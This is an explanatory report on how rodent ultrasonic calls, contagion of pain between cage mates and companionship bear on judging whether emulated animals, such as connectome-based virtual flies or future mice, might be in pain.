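# Social and vocal signs of pain in emulated animals: calls, contagion between cage mates, and the need for companions

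## Which pain signals need another animal, and why look for them in an emulation?

People who look after laboratory animals judge pain mostly from the animals' behaviour, some of which depends on which other animals are near. Rats and mice make ultrasonic calls, which are too high for people to hear. A hurt mouse can make its neighbours more sensitive to touch. How often monkeys scream, scratch and injure themselves varies with the company they have. Anyone who builds a computer model of an animal's nervous system and wants to know whether the model might be in pain will have to decide how to interpret such signs and their absence.

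A simulated rat, alone in its cage, might make no sound after a hind paw injury that would leave a living rat sore for days. It might be silent both in the range people can hear and above 20 kHz, where rats do much of their calling. The rat could be free of pain, it could be in pain but have no other rat to call to, or its builders could have left out a working larynx. No one has emulated a mammal yet, so any explanation of the silence has to be inferred from living animals and from what simulations can do at present.

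### Pain and the signs of it

Nociception is the nervous system's detection of stimuli that damage tissue or threaten to. Specialised sensory neurons respond to heat, pressure or irritant chemicals and send signals to the spinal cord and brain. Pain is the experience that often follows. The International Association for the Study of Pain defines it as an unpleasant sensory and emotional experience associated with actual or potential tissue damage, or resembling one that is. Nociception can occur without pain. An animal with a severed spinal cord still pulls its foot away from a pinch, although no signal from the foot reaches its brain.

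The most common measurement in the field is the von Frey test. An experimenter presses thin filaments, each of which bends at a known force, against the sole of an animal's paw and finds the force at which the animal pulls away. An injured mouse typically withdraws from a lighter touch than before. This heightened sensitivity is called hyperalgesia, a term that here also covers withdrawal from normally harmless touches (allodynia). The test is cheap and gives a number, but a lower threshold is direct evidence only of a change in nociception. Inferring pain requires further evidence, such as whether the animal avoids the place where it was hurt or works to get a painkiller.

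Researchers who study animal communication also distinguish signals from cues. A signal, such as an alarm call, is a behaviour or feature that evolved because of its effect on whoever perceives it. A cue also conveys information, but it did not evolve to do so. A lame horse's limp is a cue, and the smell of an injured mouse probably is too. The distinction matters for the silent rat because an animal has little reason to signal when no one is there to receive it, whereas a limp should persist in an empty room. If an animal is alone, a missing cue is therefore better evidence of comfort than a missing signal.

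### How company enters

A sign can depend on company because the animal gives it only to others. Rats in a colony give alarm calls when a cat appears, but rats that meet the cat alone mostly keep quiet. If calls of pain work the same way, a solitary rat's silence is almost no evidence that it is free of pain. Suppose, using invented numbers, that in any given hour a rat in pain has a 60% chance of calling if it has a cage mate and a 5% chance if it lives alone, and that a comfortable rat has a 2% chance either way. If an observer starts at even odds on pain and hears nothing for an hour, the probability of pain should fall to about 29% for the rat with a cage mate, but only to about 49% for the solitary rat.

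In other cases, the animal in pain gives off a signal that its neighbours detect but people don't. An untreated mouse kept near a hurt one may start to withdraw its paw from lighter filaments, so an experimenter can learn about the first mouse's condition by testing the second. A rat emulated alone has no neighbour to test. Any second animal added to the simulation would need a nervous system that the first can affect, which is much harder to provide than a way to detect sound.

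A companion can also change the pain itself. A mouse with an irritant in its belly may writhe less when a familiar mouse stays close, an effect called social buffering. Writhing can therefore be an accurate sign of pain and still mislead, because an animal alone may be in a different state from one with a companion. A solitary emulated mouse that writhed a great deal might be worse off than a living mouse with the same injury and a companion. In that case, the better response would be to reconsider keeping the emulation alone, rather than to correct the measurement.

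A real sign may involve more than one of these routes. A companion could make a rat more likely to call while also reducing its pain, and a count of calls would then mix the two effects.

### What exists in December 2026

In this report, an emulated animal is a computer model meant to reproduce an animal's nervous system closely enough to behave as the animal does, usually with a simulated body and surroundings. Specialists use a stricter definition. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) reserves the word "emulation" for a model that produces the right outputs through the same internal causes as the original, at some chosen level of biological detail, and calls a model that matches only the outputs a simulation. Its example of a simulation is a language model trained on someone's diary. The model can imitate the writer's style, but if asked about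 a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, it will probably make one up.

By that standard, there are no emulations yet, even of insects. No existing model has all the minimum ingredients that Schons lists in *Building Brains on a Computer*: a wiring diagram, some of the non-neuronal cells and modulatory systems such as hormones, accurate neural activity, and wiring that changes with experience.

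The work has gone furthest in the fruit fly. A connectome is a map of which neurons connect to which, and through how many synapses. Berg, Beckett and colleagues (2026) published the male fly's connectome in September, in *Sexual dimorphism in the complete Drosophila male central nervous system connectome*. It covers the brain and the ventral nerve cord, the fly's counterpart of a spinal cord. It has more than 166,000 neurons and 125 million connections, according to Januszewski and Jain (2026) in *A connectomics milestone*. Reconstruction took the equivalent of 44 years of human labour, according to *First complete connectome of male fly central nervous system*, a page from MRC LMB, one of the laboratories involved. A map of a female brain and nerve cord is also available. Maps that include the nerve cord let modellers follow a path from a sensory neuron to a motor neuron within one animal.

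They cannot tell from the map how strong each synapse is, how long its delay is or how excitable each cell is, so they fill the gaps with guesses, published averages or training.

Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) describes the best-known demonstration, a video in which a virtual fly walks towards food, stops to groom off imaginary dust, and eats. The brain is a network of about 140,000 simplified neurons, wired according to a female fly's connectome. Every 15 milliseconds the program passes sensory events to the brain model and a few of the model's outputs to the body. The company says its staff chose by hand how the firing of particular neurons maps onto turning or speed, and that the leg movements come from controllers trained to imitate real flies. It calls the visual input "decorative" for now. Learning, hormones and internal states such as hunger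 are largely absent.

In October, Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer and colleagues (2026) reported a stricter test in *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome*. They took the female brain-and-cord map, set every parameter to a published value, and ran the resulting 172,433 units in a simulated body with no training. The model fly reached 95% of the odour sources in nine arenas. When the team shuffled the wiring, keeping each neuron's number of connections and whether they excite or inhibit, the fly reached 18%. When they replayed the original fly's leg commands with the senses cut off, it reached 2%. The model's performance therefore depends on both the measured wiring and sensory feedback. But the network determines only whether an odour is attractive, and a hand-written rule computes the turn towards it. The model also has no neuromodulation, electrical synapses or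 spontaneous activity.

The worlds of both models include food, dust, odours and looming objects, but nothing that injures the fly. Each fly is also alone, and Zanichelli and colleagues note that isolation can make flies more aggressive and disturb their sleep.

Emulations of mammals are much further off. Dueweke (2025), writing for the Allen Institute, describes the largest detailed simulation of mouse tissue, which ran on the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku. It has almost ten million neurons and 26 billion synapses across 86 regions, but it covers only the cortex. Zanichelli and colleagues put the whole mouse brain at about 70 million neurons, most of them in the cerebellum, with perhaps 8 million more in the spinal cord. A model without a spinal cord lacks the circuits that receive signals from an injured paw and pull the paw back. The cortex simulation also isn't based on a synapse-by-synapse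 map of a mouse. The largest densely reconstructed piece of mouse brain is a cubic millimetre of visual cortex, about 0.2% of the brain.

The main obstacle to emulating a mouse, according to the report, is recording its neurons. Light scatters in tissue, which limits cell-by-cell imaging to the outer millimetre or so, and the report describes no foreseeable way to record every neuron of a mouse at once. Builders would have to predict what neurons do from their structure and chemistry, a method nobody has yet shown to work at scale. The full report puts the price of a comprehensive mouse programme somewhere between $100 million and the billions. Its short companion, *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025), lists a mouse emulation effort at a billion dollars or more, and projects that emulations of animals with fewer than a million neurons could arrive within the decade. Schons,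 who led the project, guesses that a first convincing mouse will cost about a billion dollars and arrive in the 2030s if someone first succeeds with a small brain, with a margin of error of ten times the cost and ten more years. Schons also doubts that AI will shorten this as much as readers might hope, since the slow steps involve physically handling tissue.

In the same forecast, Schons expects the first emulations to pool data from many animals. This matters for social signs because a mouse assembled that way would have no life history of its own and no cage mate it already knew, unless its builders let it acquire them.

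### Assuming the most

The usual starting point for taking pain in an emulation seriously is Sandberg (2016). *Ethics of brain emulations* holds that the moral status of animal emulations is uncertain and proposes judging their treatment by analogy with the living animal. Under its principle of assuming the most, we suppose that an emulated system could have the same mental properties as its original and treat it accordingly. If a procedure would call for an anaesthetic in a living mouse, an emulated mouse should get the equivalent. The argument is that wasting some effort on a program that feels nothing is a less serious mistake than risking severe pain, possibly in many copies at once.

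Sandberg also argues that an emulation, unlike a living animal, could in principle be given a perfect painkiller with no side effects, because whoever runs it could completely block the output of its pain systems. This works only if people know which systems those are, since any suffering produced by an unidentified part of the brain would continue.

The most serious doubt about the principle concerns hardware. Some theories of consciousness, including integrated information theory, hold that experience depends on the causal organisation of a system's physical parts, and a conventional computer chip is organised very differently from a brain, whatever program it runs. If these theories are right, a perfectly emulated rat could call, limp and guard its paw without feeling anything. Observing the rat could not show whether they are right, because rival theories predict the same behaviour. Sandberg's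 rule still applies, because it is a policy for people who do not know which theory is true. But the more weight someone gives to the hardware view, the less the rule can justify expensive precautions.

It is also unclear what counts as an emulation. After the male fly map came out in September 2026, people online had virtual flies playing video games and trading cryptocurrency, and at least one commenter worried that these people were torturing the flies. In *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, Mineault (2026) answered that virtual fly brains are not conscious. That seems too certain given the state of theories of consciousness, but the technical point is sound. Most of the demonstrations whose code Mineault could find ran no complete loop from sensation to movement, and in some of them a flexible trained program produced the behavior while the connectome contributed little or nothing. The case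 for assuming the most is weak when an emulation reproduces so little of the original animal.

### Why not just read the neurons?

Calls and paw withdrawals may still be worth studying in an emulation, even though its owner can inspect every simulated neuron at every instant, which nobody can do with a living rat.

Neurons aren't labelled by function. In living animals, researchers identify a group of cells as involved in pain by showing that its activity rises with injury and falls with painkillers, and that silencing it stops the animal from licking the wound or avoiding the place where it was hurt. Nearly every step relies on behaviour. Without it, researchers would have 70 million traces of electrical activity and no way to tell which of them, if any, amount to pain.

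In the fly model of Minnick and colleagues, whether the fly appeared to avoid an odour depended on how the team translated neural activity into movement. They trained the fly to avoid the odour by weakening certain synapses in the mushroom body, the fly's centre for learning about smells. When they based movement on the balance between the output neurons that drive approach and those that drive avoidance, none of 20 trained flies reached the odour. When they used the total activity of all the output neurons instead, with the same training, all 20 did. Someone who looked at the total would have concluded that the odour still attracted the fly. The team had grounds to prefer the balance because earlier experimenters had worked out, in living flies, which of these neurons drive which behaviour.

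The same model also shows that behaviour can look right but have the wrong cause. In the untuned version, the trained flies seemed to have learned to dislike a particular smell. But control flies that got the training signal without the odour also came to avoid it, so the flies had not learned to link the two. In the neural record, about two thirds of the relevant cells fired whether or not there was an odour (in a real fly, 5 to 10% respond to any one odour), so the training signal weakened their synapses either way. A fly body can also walk like a fly when a worm's wiring drives it through a trained decoder. We can therefore use neural activity to check whether behaviour has the right cause, as well as using behaviour to calibrate how we read neural activity.

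Zanichelli and colleagues include rich social behaviour among the things a good mouse simulation should reproduce, so the social signs of pain can also be used to test the model. But every calibration depends on the animals used and how they were housed. If researchers learn to recognise pain-related activity in mice that live in pairs, and company changes both what those mice feel and what they show, they may misread the same activity in an emulated mouse that has never met another.

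## Do rats and mice call when they are in pain, and does company matter?

Between them, rats and mice make ultrasonic calls when they play, mate, explore a new cage, lose a fight or smell a cat. A count of calls is therefore a poor measure of pain unless we know which calls they are and what else could have prompted them.

Researchers know much more about calling in rats than in mice. Venkatraman, Bretl and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Induced Ultrasonic Vocalization in Laboratory Rats and Mice*, reviewed 148 studies of calling under stress, of which 121 used rats and 25 used mice. Thirty-four of the rat studies but only one of the mouse studies gave the animals electric shocks to the feet.

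### The calls and what prompts them

A rat or mouse pup that has fallen out of the nest calls, and its mother fetches it. The calling usually peaks at six to ten days of age and has almost stopped by weaning, at about three weeks. Being alone prompts these calls, but company still affects them. Brudzynski (2021), in *Biological Functions of Rat Ultrasonic Vocalizations, Arousal Mechanisms, and Call Initiation*, reports that rat pups of two weeks or older call much less when an adult male is nearby, and that a pup calls more in isolation if it has just been with its mother.

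In a master's thesis on mice, *Female- and Intruder-Induced Ultrasonic Vocalizations as Proxy Indicators for Animal Well-Being*, Smith (2019) rejected isolation calls as a measure of pain because so many unpleasant things set them off. Smith also describes a dispute over whether the calls are cries for help. On one account, the sound is a by-product of a chilled pup squeezing its abdomen to keep blood flowing to its heart. Rat pups can't hear until about day 12, so younger pups can't be listening for a reply.

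Adult rats call in two main bands. Calls of around 22 kHz (18 to 32 kHz) mostly accompany bad situations, and calls of around 50 kHz (35 to 70 kHz) mostly accompany good ones. A 22 kHz call that lasts 300 milliseconds or more serves as an alarm. According to Brudzynski, a rat that has seen a cat gives these calls repeatedly from relative safety and continues for about half an hour after the cat has left. Rats also call at 22 kHz after losing a fight, after a foot shock or an unexpected puff of air, and for many hours during withdrawal from cocaine or heroin. The link with bad situations isn't perfect, since males also call at 22 kHz after ejaculating.

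Nobody has settled what the shorter 22 kHz calls mean. Some researchers think they signal discomfort with no outside cause. But in an experiment Brudzynski describes, rats made very short calls, lasting 10 to 20 milliseconds, while poking their noses into holes to switch off a light, which looks more like curiosity.

Rats make 50 kHz calls most often during play, and also when a person tickles them. The calls that stay at one pitch seem to keep a rat in touch with familiar companions, including absent ones.

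Adult mice call mainly in sexual or peaceful encounters. A male gives long runs of calls, often described as songs, when he meets a female or smells her urine. A female calls about as much when a strange female enters her cage.

Both species also squeak audibly when something bites or pinches them. Brudzynski argues that a rat aims its squeals at predators and other large animals, including people, and so doesn't need another rat present to squeal. Squeaks can extend well into the ultrasonic range, so it is easy to mistake them for ultrasonic calls. Kasai, Ukai and colleagues (2025), in *Pain-stimulated ultrasound vocalizations and their impact on pain response in mice*, put a clip on a restrained mouse's tail and recorded its cries. They played other mice only the part above 20 kHz, which was the upper part of a squeak rather than a separate ultrasonic call for pain.

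### Expression or communication?

Some researchers treat a call as part of an emotional state, like a groan, and count calls to measure how strong that state is. Others think animals call to influence other animals, in which case the number of calls also depends on who is listening. If calls only express a state, a rat should call as much alone as in company, as long as company doesn't change how it feels, whereas if calls are messages, it should call less when alone.

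There is good evidence that rats call even when alone. Most studies of the alarm calls that follow shocks, air puffs and sudden noises tested single rats in laboratory cages. Brudzynski's group once recorded a rat sitting quietly in its cage that started calling at 22 kHz for no reason that a person could detect. The physiology also fits the view that the calls express emotion. Activity in a brain pathway that uses acetylcholine produces both anxiety and 22 kHz calls, while activity in a dopamine pathway produces both pleasure and 50 kHz calls.

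There is also good evidence that the audience matters. Rats direct their alarm calls at the rest of the colony, not at the cat. In another experiment in Brudzynski's review, pairs of rats learned to poke their noses into holes at the same time for sugar. They did worse when a partition kept them from hearing each other, and recovered when wire mesh replaced it. Pups go quiet near an adult male, though they are presumably no less distressed.

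Brudzynski combines the two readings, arguing that emotional arousal starts every call but that animals call to affect other animals and so change the situation that aroused them. This seems right but incomplete. To interpret a lone animal's silence, we would also need to know how much more a rat in a given amount of pain calls when it has an audience.

Calling may not increase steadily with distress, either. Brudzynski suggested in earlier work that a rat that is already calling stops when it is hurt, probably because it becomes too anxious to continue. If so, a moderately uncomfortable rat could be noisier than one in severe pain.

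### Why mice have no clear distress call

The rough division into good and bad bands does not hold for mice. Jirkof, Rudeck and Lewejohann (2019), in *Assessing Affective State in Laboratory Rodents to Promote Animal Welfare*, concluded that no frequency or pattern of mouse calls clearly separates good states from bad ones. For example, ultrasonic calls helped to show that euthanasia by gradually filling a chamber with carbon dioxide distresses rats, but researchers who tested different inhaled agents on mice detected no call that indicated a negative state.

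Venkatraman and colleagues disagree, saying in their introduction that both rats and mice call at around 22 kHz when unhappy. They seem to be generalising from rats, since the studies they collected include only one test of foot shock in mice.

Smith's explanation is that adult mice use ultrasound mostly in non-aggressive encounters with other mice, so they may never have evolved a separate alarm call like the rat's. Their calls do change in bad conditions, but only by degree. Mice under restraint call more often and more loudly, and mice in a brightly lit new enclosure call at lower frequencies than mice in a dim one. Wild male house mice may be an exception, as they gave a few unusually high-frequency calls after an injection that made them ill. Smith looked for these calls in laboratory mice given similar treatment but did not find them.

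### Pain made lone rats quieter

In the broadest test of calling under pain, *What do ultrasound vocalizations really mean in rats*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2024) recorded rats for 30 minutes in a soundproof chamber, without touching them, under five kinds of pain. Three came from injections just before the recording: bee venom or formalin into a hind paw, or acetic acid into the belly. For the fourth, they injected complete Freund's adjuvant, a mixture that causes lasting inflammation, into a hind paw and recorded different rats half an hour and 24 hours later. For the fifth, they cut two of the three branches of the sciatic nerve and recorded 14 or 30 days later. Each of these seven groups had eight males, recorded alone.

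For comparison, the team recorded eight healthy males alone, six pairs of healthy males, and six pairs in which one male was healthy and the other had received bee venom. They also recorded healthy females, alone and in pairs, and found no difference between the sexes in the number of calls. They tested the effects of pain only in males.

The rats in pain made fewer calls than the healthy lone rats at both 22 kHz and 50 kHz, except that the group with 30-day-old nerve injuries had gone back to a normal number of 50 kHz calls. The gap was widest in the first five minutes, when healthy rats called most.

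Long 22 kHz alarm calls, which people might expect from a suffering rat, were almost absent. Only 5 of the 88 males gave any. All five were lone rats in pain, each from a different group. This is weak evidence that pain prompts these calls, because if five callers were picked at random from the 88 males, all of them would be among the 56 lone rats in pain about one time in ten.

Painkillers prevented or reversed the drop in calling. Lidocaine, a local anaesthetic, kept calling at normal levels when the team injected it into the paw before the bee venom or the adjuvant. Gabapentin and amitriptyline, which doctors prescribe for nerve pain, restored calling in rats with cut nerves. None of the three drugs made healthy rats call more, so the drugs did not simply increase calling in all rats.

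Yu and colleagues conclude that continuing pain impairs the brain circuits for calling. A less specific explanation is that the rats lost interest in whatever they would have called about. They had lived four to six to a cage, and each had just been moved alone to a new place. Brudzynski reports that rats call when they explore somewhere new and for a while after losing their companions, which would account for the burst in the first five minutes. A rat with a sore paw may not care to explore or to find its cage mates. Rodents in pain also do less of other things they normally do. Mice, for example, dig less after surgery.

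On either explanation, a rat may be silent because it is in pain, not only because it has nobody to call to. If healthy rats reliably call when they arrive in a new cage, one that stays silent is more likely to be in pain than one that calls. But this comparison works only if we know how much that kind of rat calls when it is comfortable. Yu and colleagues' lone rats had been alone for half an hour at most, so their results don't give a normal rate for a rat emulated alone from the start, which would have no cage mates to miss.

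### Was it really calling that fell?

Rodents also make ultrasound by moving about. Yu and colleagues counted sounds above 35 decibels in either band, and describe no step to remove noise from walking, scratching or rearing. A rat with a sore paw moves less, so the count could have fallen even if the rats called as much as before. The painkiller results don't rule this out, because a rat that stops hurting starts moving again.

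Smith used an ultrasonic microphone to measure how active mice were, by counting the bursts of noise their movements made. The method worked well enough to show that sick mice had become much less active.

Noise may not explain the whole result. Two rats should make more noise than one, yet the pairs' counts were no higher than lone rats' counts. Thirty days after nerve injury, the count was down only in the lower band, whereas scratching and footsteps would probably register in both. Part of the drop may still be noise, which someone could check by going through the recordings by eye and counting only sounds shaped like calls, as Smith did.

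### What a companion can hide

Lone healthy rats called as often as healthy pairs. Yu and colleagues infer from this that social contact is not decisive in triggering short 22 kHz calls or 50 kHz calls. This supports the view that the calls express emotion, since a rat that called only to others would have stayed quiet when alone.

However, their detector could not tell which rat was calling. If the figure for a pair is the total for the cage, as it seems to be, two rats together made only about as many calls as one rat alone. In that case, either each rat called half as much or one did most of the calling. The pairs' calls were also quieter. So company may well have changed the rats' behaviour, perhaps because rats that are together need fewer calls to keep in touch.

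Pairs with one hurt rat called as much as healthy pairs. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each rat in a healthy pair makes 50 calls in half an hour and that bee venom cuts a rat's calling by 80%. A pair with one hurt rat should then make 60 calls instead of 100. With six pairs in each group and rats that vary a lot, a fall of this size would be easy to miss. The healthy rat might also have called more and made up the difference, or company might have eased the hurt rat's pain or given it a reason to go on calling. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot rule out an easing of pain.

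Whichever of these is right, someone monitoring the cage would have found nothing wrong. With a single microphone over a group cage, they could miss one rat's silence, which would be obvious if the rat were alone. An array of microphones can solve this by locating the source of each call, and researchers have used one to separate the calls of courting male and female mice. This would be even easier in a simulation, because the program could log which animal had called.

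### Why other studies disagree

Other researchers have found that pain makes rats call more or makes no difference. After formalin injections, for example, some teams counted more 22 kHz calls and others saw no change. Kim, Lim and colleagues (2014), in *The Edible Brown Seaweed Ecklonia cava Reduces Hypersensitivity*, made an incision in rats' paws and counted calls at 22 to 27 kHz for ten minutes. They took a lower count as evidence that their seaweed extract relieved pain. But given Yu and colleagues' findings, a lower count could have meant that the rats were in more pain.

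Yu and colleagues suggest that whether rats in pain call depends largely on whether anyone touches them, just as patients may lie quietly with an injury but cry out if somebody presses on it. Many of the studies that found more calling did use a stimulus of this kind. Presto, Ji and colleagues (2021), in *Fear Extinction-Based Inter-Individual and Sex Differences*, pressed hard on rats' hind paws for ten seconds and recorded both audible squeaks and calls at about 25 kHz. Some of the rats had nerve injuries and others had had only sham surgery. The researchers had first sorted the rats by how readily they unlearned a fear. Those that unlearned it poorly called more when pressed, although the groups' reflexes did not differ. The calls therefore seem to depend on something emotional that a paw-withdrawal test misses. This supports using them to measure pain, but it also means that two rats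 with the same injury can call at quite different rates because one is more fearful.

Calvino and colleagues (1996) counted arthritic rats' calls at 22 to 28 kHz. Yu and colleagues also list this study among those in which pain increased calling, and they class the pain as evoked. Jourdan and colleagues (2002) looked for a sign of chronic pain in rats' ultrasonic calls but found no feature that tracked it.

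The results for mice are just as mixed. Williams, Riskin and Mott (2008), in *Ultrasonic Sound as an Indicator of Acute Pain in Laboratory Mice*, recorded 109 young mice while a handler held them and snipped the tip of the tail, notched an ear, or only pretended to. Of the 55 mice the handler cut, 19 made a sound, compared with 2 of the 54 in the sham groups. People could hear all 21 calls, so the ultrasonic microphone detected no additional ones.

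By these figures, a squeak is much more informative than silence. If the odds that a mouse has just been cut start out even, hearing a squeak raises the probability to about 90%, but hearing nothing lowers it only to about 40%. Williams and colleagues point out that the silent mice may not have been in much pain, since a tail snip or an ear notch might be minor to a mouse. They had no group given painkillers to test this.

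Smith reports that in a study by Wallace and colleagues (2005), mice with formalin in a limb made no sound when the experimenters tested the limb with pressure. Wallace and colleagues concluded that ultrasonic calls do not correlate with behavioural measures of lasting pain in rodents.

The best case that mice call when in pain comes from Kurejova, Nattenmüller and colleagues (2010), in *An improved behavioural assay demonstrates that ultrasound vocalizations constitute a reliable indicator*. They thought earlier studies had failed because of fear, novelty and noise, and set out to remove all three. They recorded each mouse alone, because a second mouse might frighten it or make calls of its own. They lined the chamber walls with a soft polymer to deaden the sound of scratching, and an observer excluded periods when the mouse was walking, scratching or rearing. They also let the mice get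 used to the chamber, with three 15-minute visits the day before recording and ten minutes on the day.

Under these conditions, mice with the same kind of nerve injury that Yu and colleagues used in rats called more than sham-operated mice in the second, third and fourth weeks. Mice with a tumour in the heel bone had doubled their calling by day 7 and reached two and a half times their starting rate by day 12. Gabapentin reversed the increase in the mice with nerve injuries, and the opioid fentanyl reversed it in the mice with tumours.

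By six weeks, the nerve-injured mice no longer called more than the others, but their paws stayed sensitive to von Frey filaments for more than eight weeks. Kurejova and colleagues infer that the continuing pain had faded while the sensitivity to touch remained. This is plausible, and may also explain why 50 kHz calls had recovered in Yu and colleagues' rats at 30 days. But we would see the same result if the mice were still in pain and had eventually given up calling.

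The experiments were small, with five mice per group in the main comparison after nerve injury. Kurejova and colleagues do not report whether the observer who chose which periods to exclude knew which mice were injured. The fentanyl result is also weaker than it looks, because opioids can quieten a rodent that is afraid of another animal rather than in pain. Brudzynski reports that when a rat intrudes on another's cage, morphine reduces the intruder's ultrasonic calls but not its audible ones.

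The same injury and the same drug had opposite effects on mice and rats. This may reflect a difference between species or the noise in the rat recordings, but familiarity with the chamber seems at least as likely an explanation. Yu and colleagues gave their rats two weeks to settle into the animal facility but mention no earlier visits to the recording chamber. A healthy rodent calls a lot in a strange place, so pain can reduce its calling. Once it knows the place, it calls little, and any calls caused by pain can stand out. This fits Kurejova and colleagues' finding that, among mice new to the chamber, injured and sham-operated animals called at similar rates. Repeating the rat experiment with rats that already know the chamber could test the idea. If this explanation is right, neither more calls nor fewer would be a general sign of pain.

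### Calls prompted by a female or an intruder

Mice call readily in certain social situations, so Smith prompted the calls and checked whether they stopped. This avoids the main weakness of listening for spontaneous calls, because a healthy animal's response is known in advance. Smith housed male mice with a female overnight. A week later, Smith gave each male a cotton bud soaked in fresh female urine and counted the male's calls for two minutes, starting from the first call. To test females, Smith put an unfamiliar female in the resident female's cage.

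Smith then injected some of the mice with lipopolysaccharide, a component of bacterial cell walls that causes inflammation, sickness and greater sensitivity to pain. The injected males stopped calling in response to urine, and all but three of the injected females stopped calling when they met an intruder. Mice injected with salt water went on calling. Most of the mice given lipopolysaccharide were already silent one hour after the injection. An observer who scored photographs of them without knowing their treatment saw little wrong with them at that point, but by three hours they looked ill.

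This is an impressive warning of illness, but it doesn't distinguish a mouse in pain from one that feels sick. Lipopolysaccharide also makes mice lethargic and lowers their testosterone, and either could make a male less interested in a female.

Smith's other experiment was closer to a test of pain. Males had a vasectomy or only the anaesthetic, and half of each group got a long-acting form of the painkiller buprenorphine. Four hours after surgery, the six males that had a vasectomy without the painkiller made an average of 59 calls, down from 212. Calling did not change significantly in the males that had surgery with the painkiller or in those that had only the anaesthetic.

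Smith's evidence does not firmly support the conclusion that the calls can reveal pain after surgery. The four groups did not differ significantly from one another at any time, so the conclusion relies on a significant fall in one group and the lack of one in the others. The method is also inconsistent. Smith dropped 13 of the 38 males because they did not call reliably even before surgery, and most of the variation in the remaining mice was from day to day within the same animal. Males in the first batch called about twice as much as those in later batches, possibly because the females that supplied the urine had grown older.

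The males that had surgery with the painkiller were less active than usual at four hours, but their calling had not fallen significantly. This favours the method because, at least in this group, the number of calls was not just a measure of how much the mice moved.

The test depends on other mice less than it first appears to. Males need only the urine, provided that it is a few minutes old and they have met a female before. Females will call to a female intruder even if the intruder is under anaesthetic. After several days of testing, some of Smith's males began calling before the urine arrived, apparently because they had learned to expect it. An animal emulated alone might therefore need a convincing smell and some social experience, but not necessarily a second animal that responds.

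### The calls compared

| Call | Does it need company? | How well does it track pain? |
|---|---|---|
| Pup isolation call | No. Being alone prompts it, but the rate depends on who is near or has just left. | Poorly. Cold and many other unpleasant things also prompt it. |
| Long 22 kHz call (rats) | Not strictly. Rats direct it at their colony, but lone rats give it after shocks and frights. | Poorly in rats that nobody touches: 5 of 56 lone males in pain gave any. |
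| Short 22 kHz call (rats) | No. Lone healthy rats gave as many as pairs. | Uncertain. It fell under pain in Yu and colleagues' rats, possibly in part because they moved less. Many other studies do not separate it from the long call. |
| 50 kHz call (rats) | No, though play and contact prompt it. | Uncertain. It fell under most kinds of pain but was normal 30 days after nerve injury. |
| Spontaneous ultrasonic call (adult mice) | No. | Uncertain. It rose with nerve injury and bone cancer in mice that knew the chamber, and other teams found nothing. |
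| Call prompted by a female or an intruder (mice) | Yes, but fresh urine or an unconscious mouse is enough. | It stops in sick mice. The evidence for pain after surgery is weak. |
| Audible squeak | No other rodent needed. | A squeak is good evidence that something has just hurt the animal. Silence is weak evidence that nothing has. |

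## How does pain spread from one rodent to another?

A hurt mouse can change how a healthy mouse responds to touch, even if neither makes a sound. Researchers call the animal with the painful condition the demonstrator and the untreated animal near it the bystander. If the bystander becomes more sensitive only because it was near the demonstrator or perceived its sounds or smells, they call the result social transfer of pain. Despite the name, the usual evidence is a lower threshold on the von Frey test, which doesn't necessarily mean the bystander is in pain.

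How much we can infer about the demonstrator from the bystander's paw sensitivity depends on what the bystander is responding to. It could be a sign of pain, or of something that often accompanies pain, such as fear or illness.

### Mice that writhe together

In *Social Modulation of Pain as Evidence for Empathy in Mice* (2006), Langford, Crager and colleagues injected mice in the belly with dilute acetic acid, which makes them writhe, and watched them in clear plastic cylinders. Some mice were alone, and others shared a cylinder with a mouse that had received either the same injection or none. Mice writhed more beside another writhing mouse than alone, but only if the two were cage mates. Cage mates also writhed at the same moments more often than chance would predict, and more often than strangers did. Both effects took two to three weeks of living together to develop.

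The team then blocked one sense at a time. Deaf mice still writhed more beside a writhing cage mate, and so did mice with a damaged sense of smell. An opaque barrier between the two mice removed the effect, so the effect seems to depend on sight in this set-up. The result for smell is less conclusive because the treatment spared the vomeronasal organ, a second smell organ that detects pheromones. Mice also probably need smell to tell a cage mate from a stranger.

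Langford and colleagues tested whether mice that writhe together are only copying each other. They injected one of two cage mates with the acid and aimed a hot beam of light at both mice's paws. The uninjected mouse became as sensitive to heat as the injected one, and the more one mouse writhed, the more sensitive the other was. Imitation can't explain this result, because pulling a paw away from heat is a different movement from writhing. The effect did not appear between mice that were strangers.

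A cage mate's presence could also make a mouse show less pain. When the team injected the paws of two cage mates with different strengths of formalin, the mouse given the strong dose licked its paw less than it would have if both had received that dose.

Other studies using this design have had mixed results. Martin, Poulson and colleagues (2021), in *Altered nociceptive behavior and emotional contagion of pain in mouse models*, found the same increase in a common laboratory strain, with both acid and formalin, and again only between cage mates. But Gioiosa, Chiarotti and colleagues (2009), in *A Trouble Shared Is a Trouble Halved*, found that mice injected with formalin responded less when their partner had also been injected than when the partner was unhurt. The two set-ups were similar, so the direction of the effect may depend on details of the mice or their housing that nobody has identified.

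### A room full of sensitive mice

Monique Smith (not the Smith who wrote the thesis on mouse calls) found a longer-range effect by accident while studying alcohol withdrawal as a graduate student. According to *I Feel Your Pain* (Sukel, 2021), she noticed that the control mice, which drank only water, had also become hypersensitive, and at first she suspected that they had somehow got into the alcohol.

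In *Social transfer of pain in mice*, Smith, Hostetler and colleagues (2016) compared untreated mice that lived in the same room as hurt mice with untreated mice in a separate room. Each mouse had its own cage with an open wire top, 5 to 15 centimetres from the next cage, so mice in the same room shared the air but couldn't touch.

In the first version, eight mice received complete Freund's adjuvant, which causes inflammation, in a hind paw. Eight more in the same room received a harmless salt solution, and another eight received the salt solution in a different room. The mice in the different room were slightly sore from the injection and soon recovered. The salt-injected mice that shared a room with the inflamed mice stayed sensitive for the whole two weeks of testing, though less so than the inflamed mice.

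In the second version, the team gave the demonstrators large slow-release doses of morphine and tested them 48 hours after each dose, when they were in withdrawal, which makes animals more sensitive to pain. The demonstrators' untreated neighbours also became more sensitive to pain.

In the third version, the demonstrators could choose between water and alcohol, and once a week the team took the alcohol away for 24 hours. By the third withdrawal, these mice pulled away at a force 68% below their starting level. Water drinkers in the same room pulled away at a force 62% below theirs, while water drinkers in a separate room had not changed. Among females, the water drinkers in the same room became even more sensitive than the withdrawn mice. Mice that could drink alcohol without interruption did not become more sensitive, and neither did their neighbours, which rules out the smell of alcohol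 or the sight of drunk mice as the cause.

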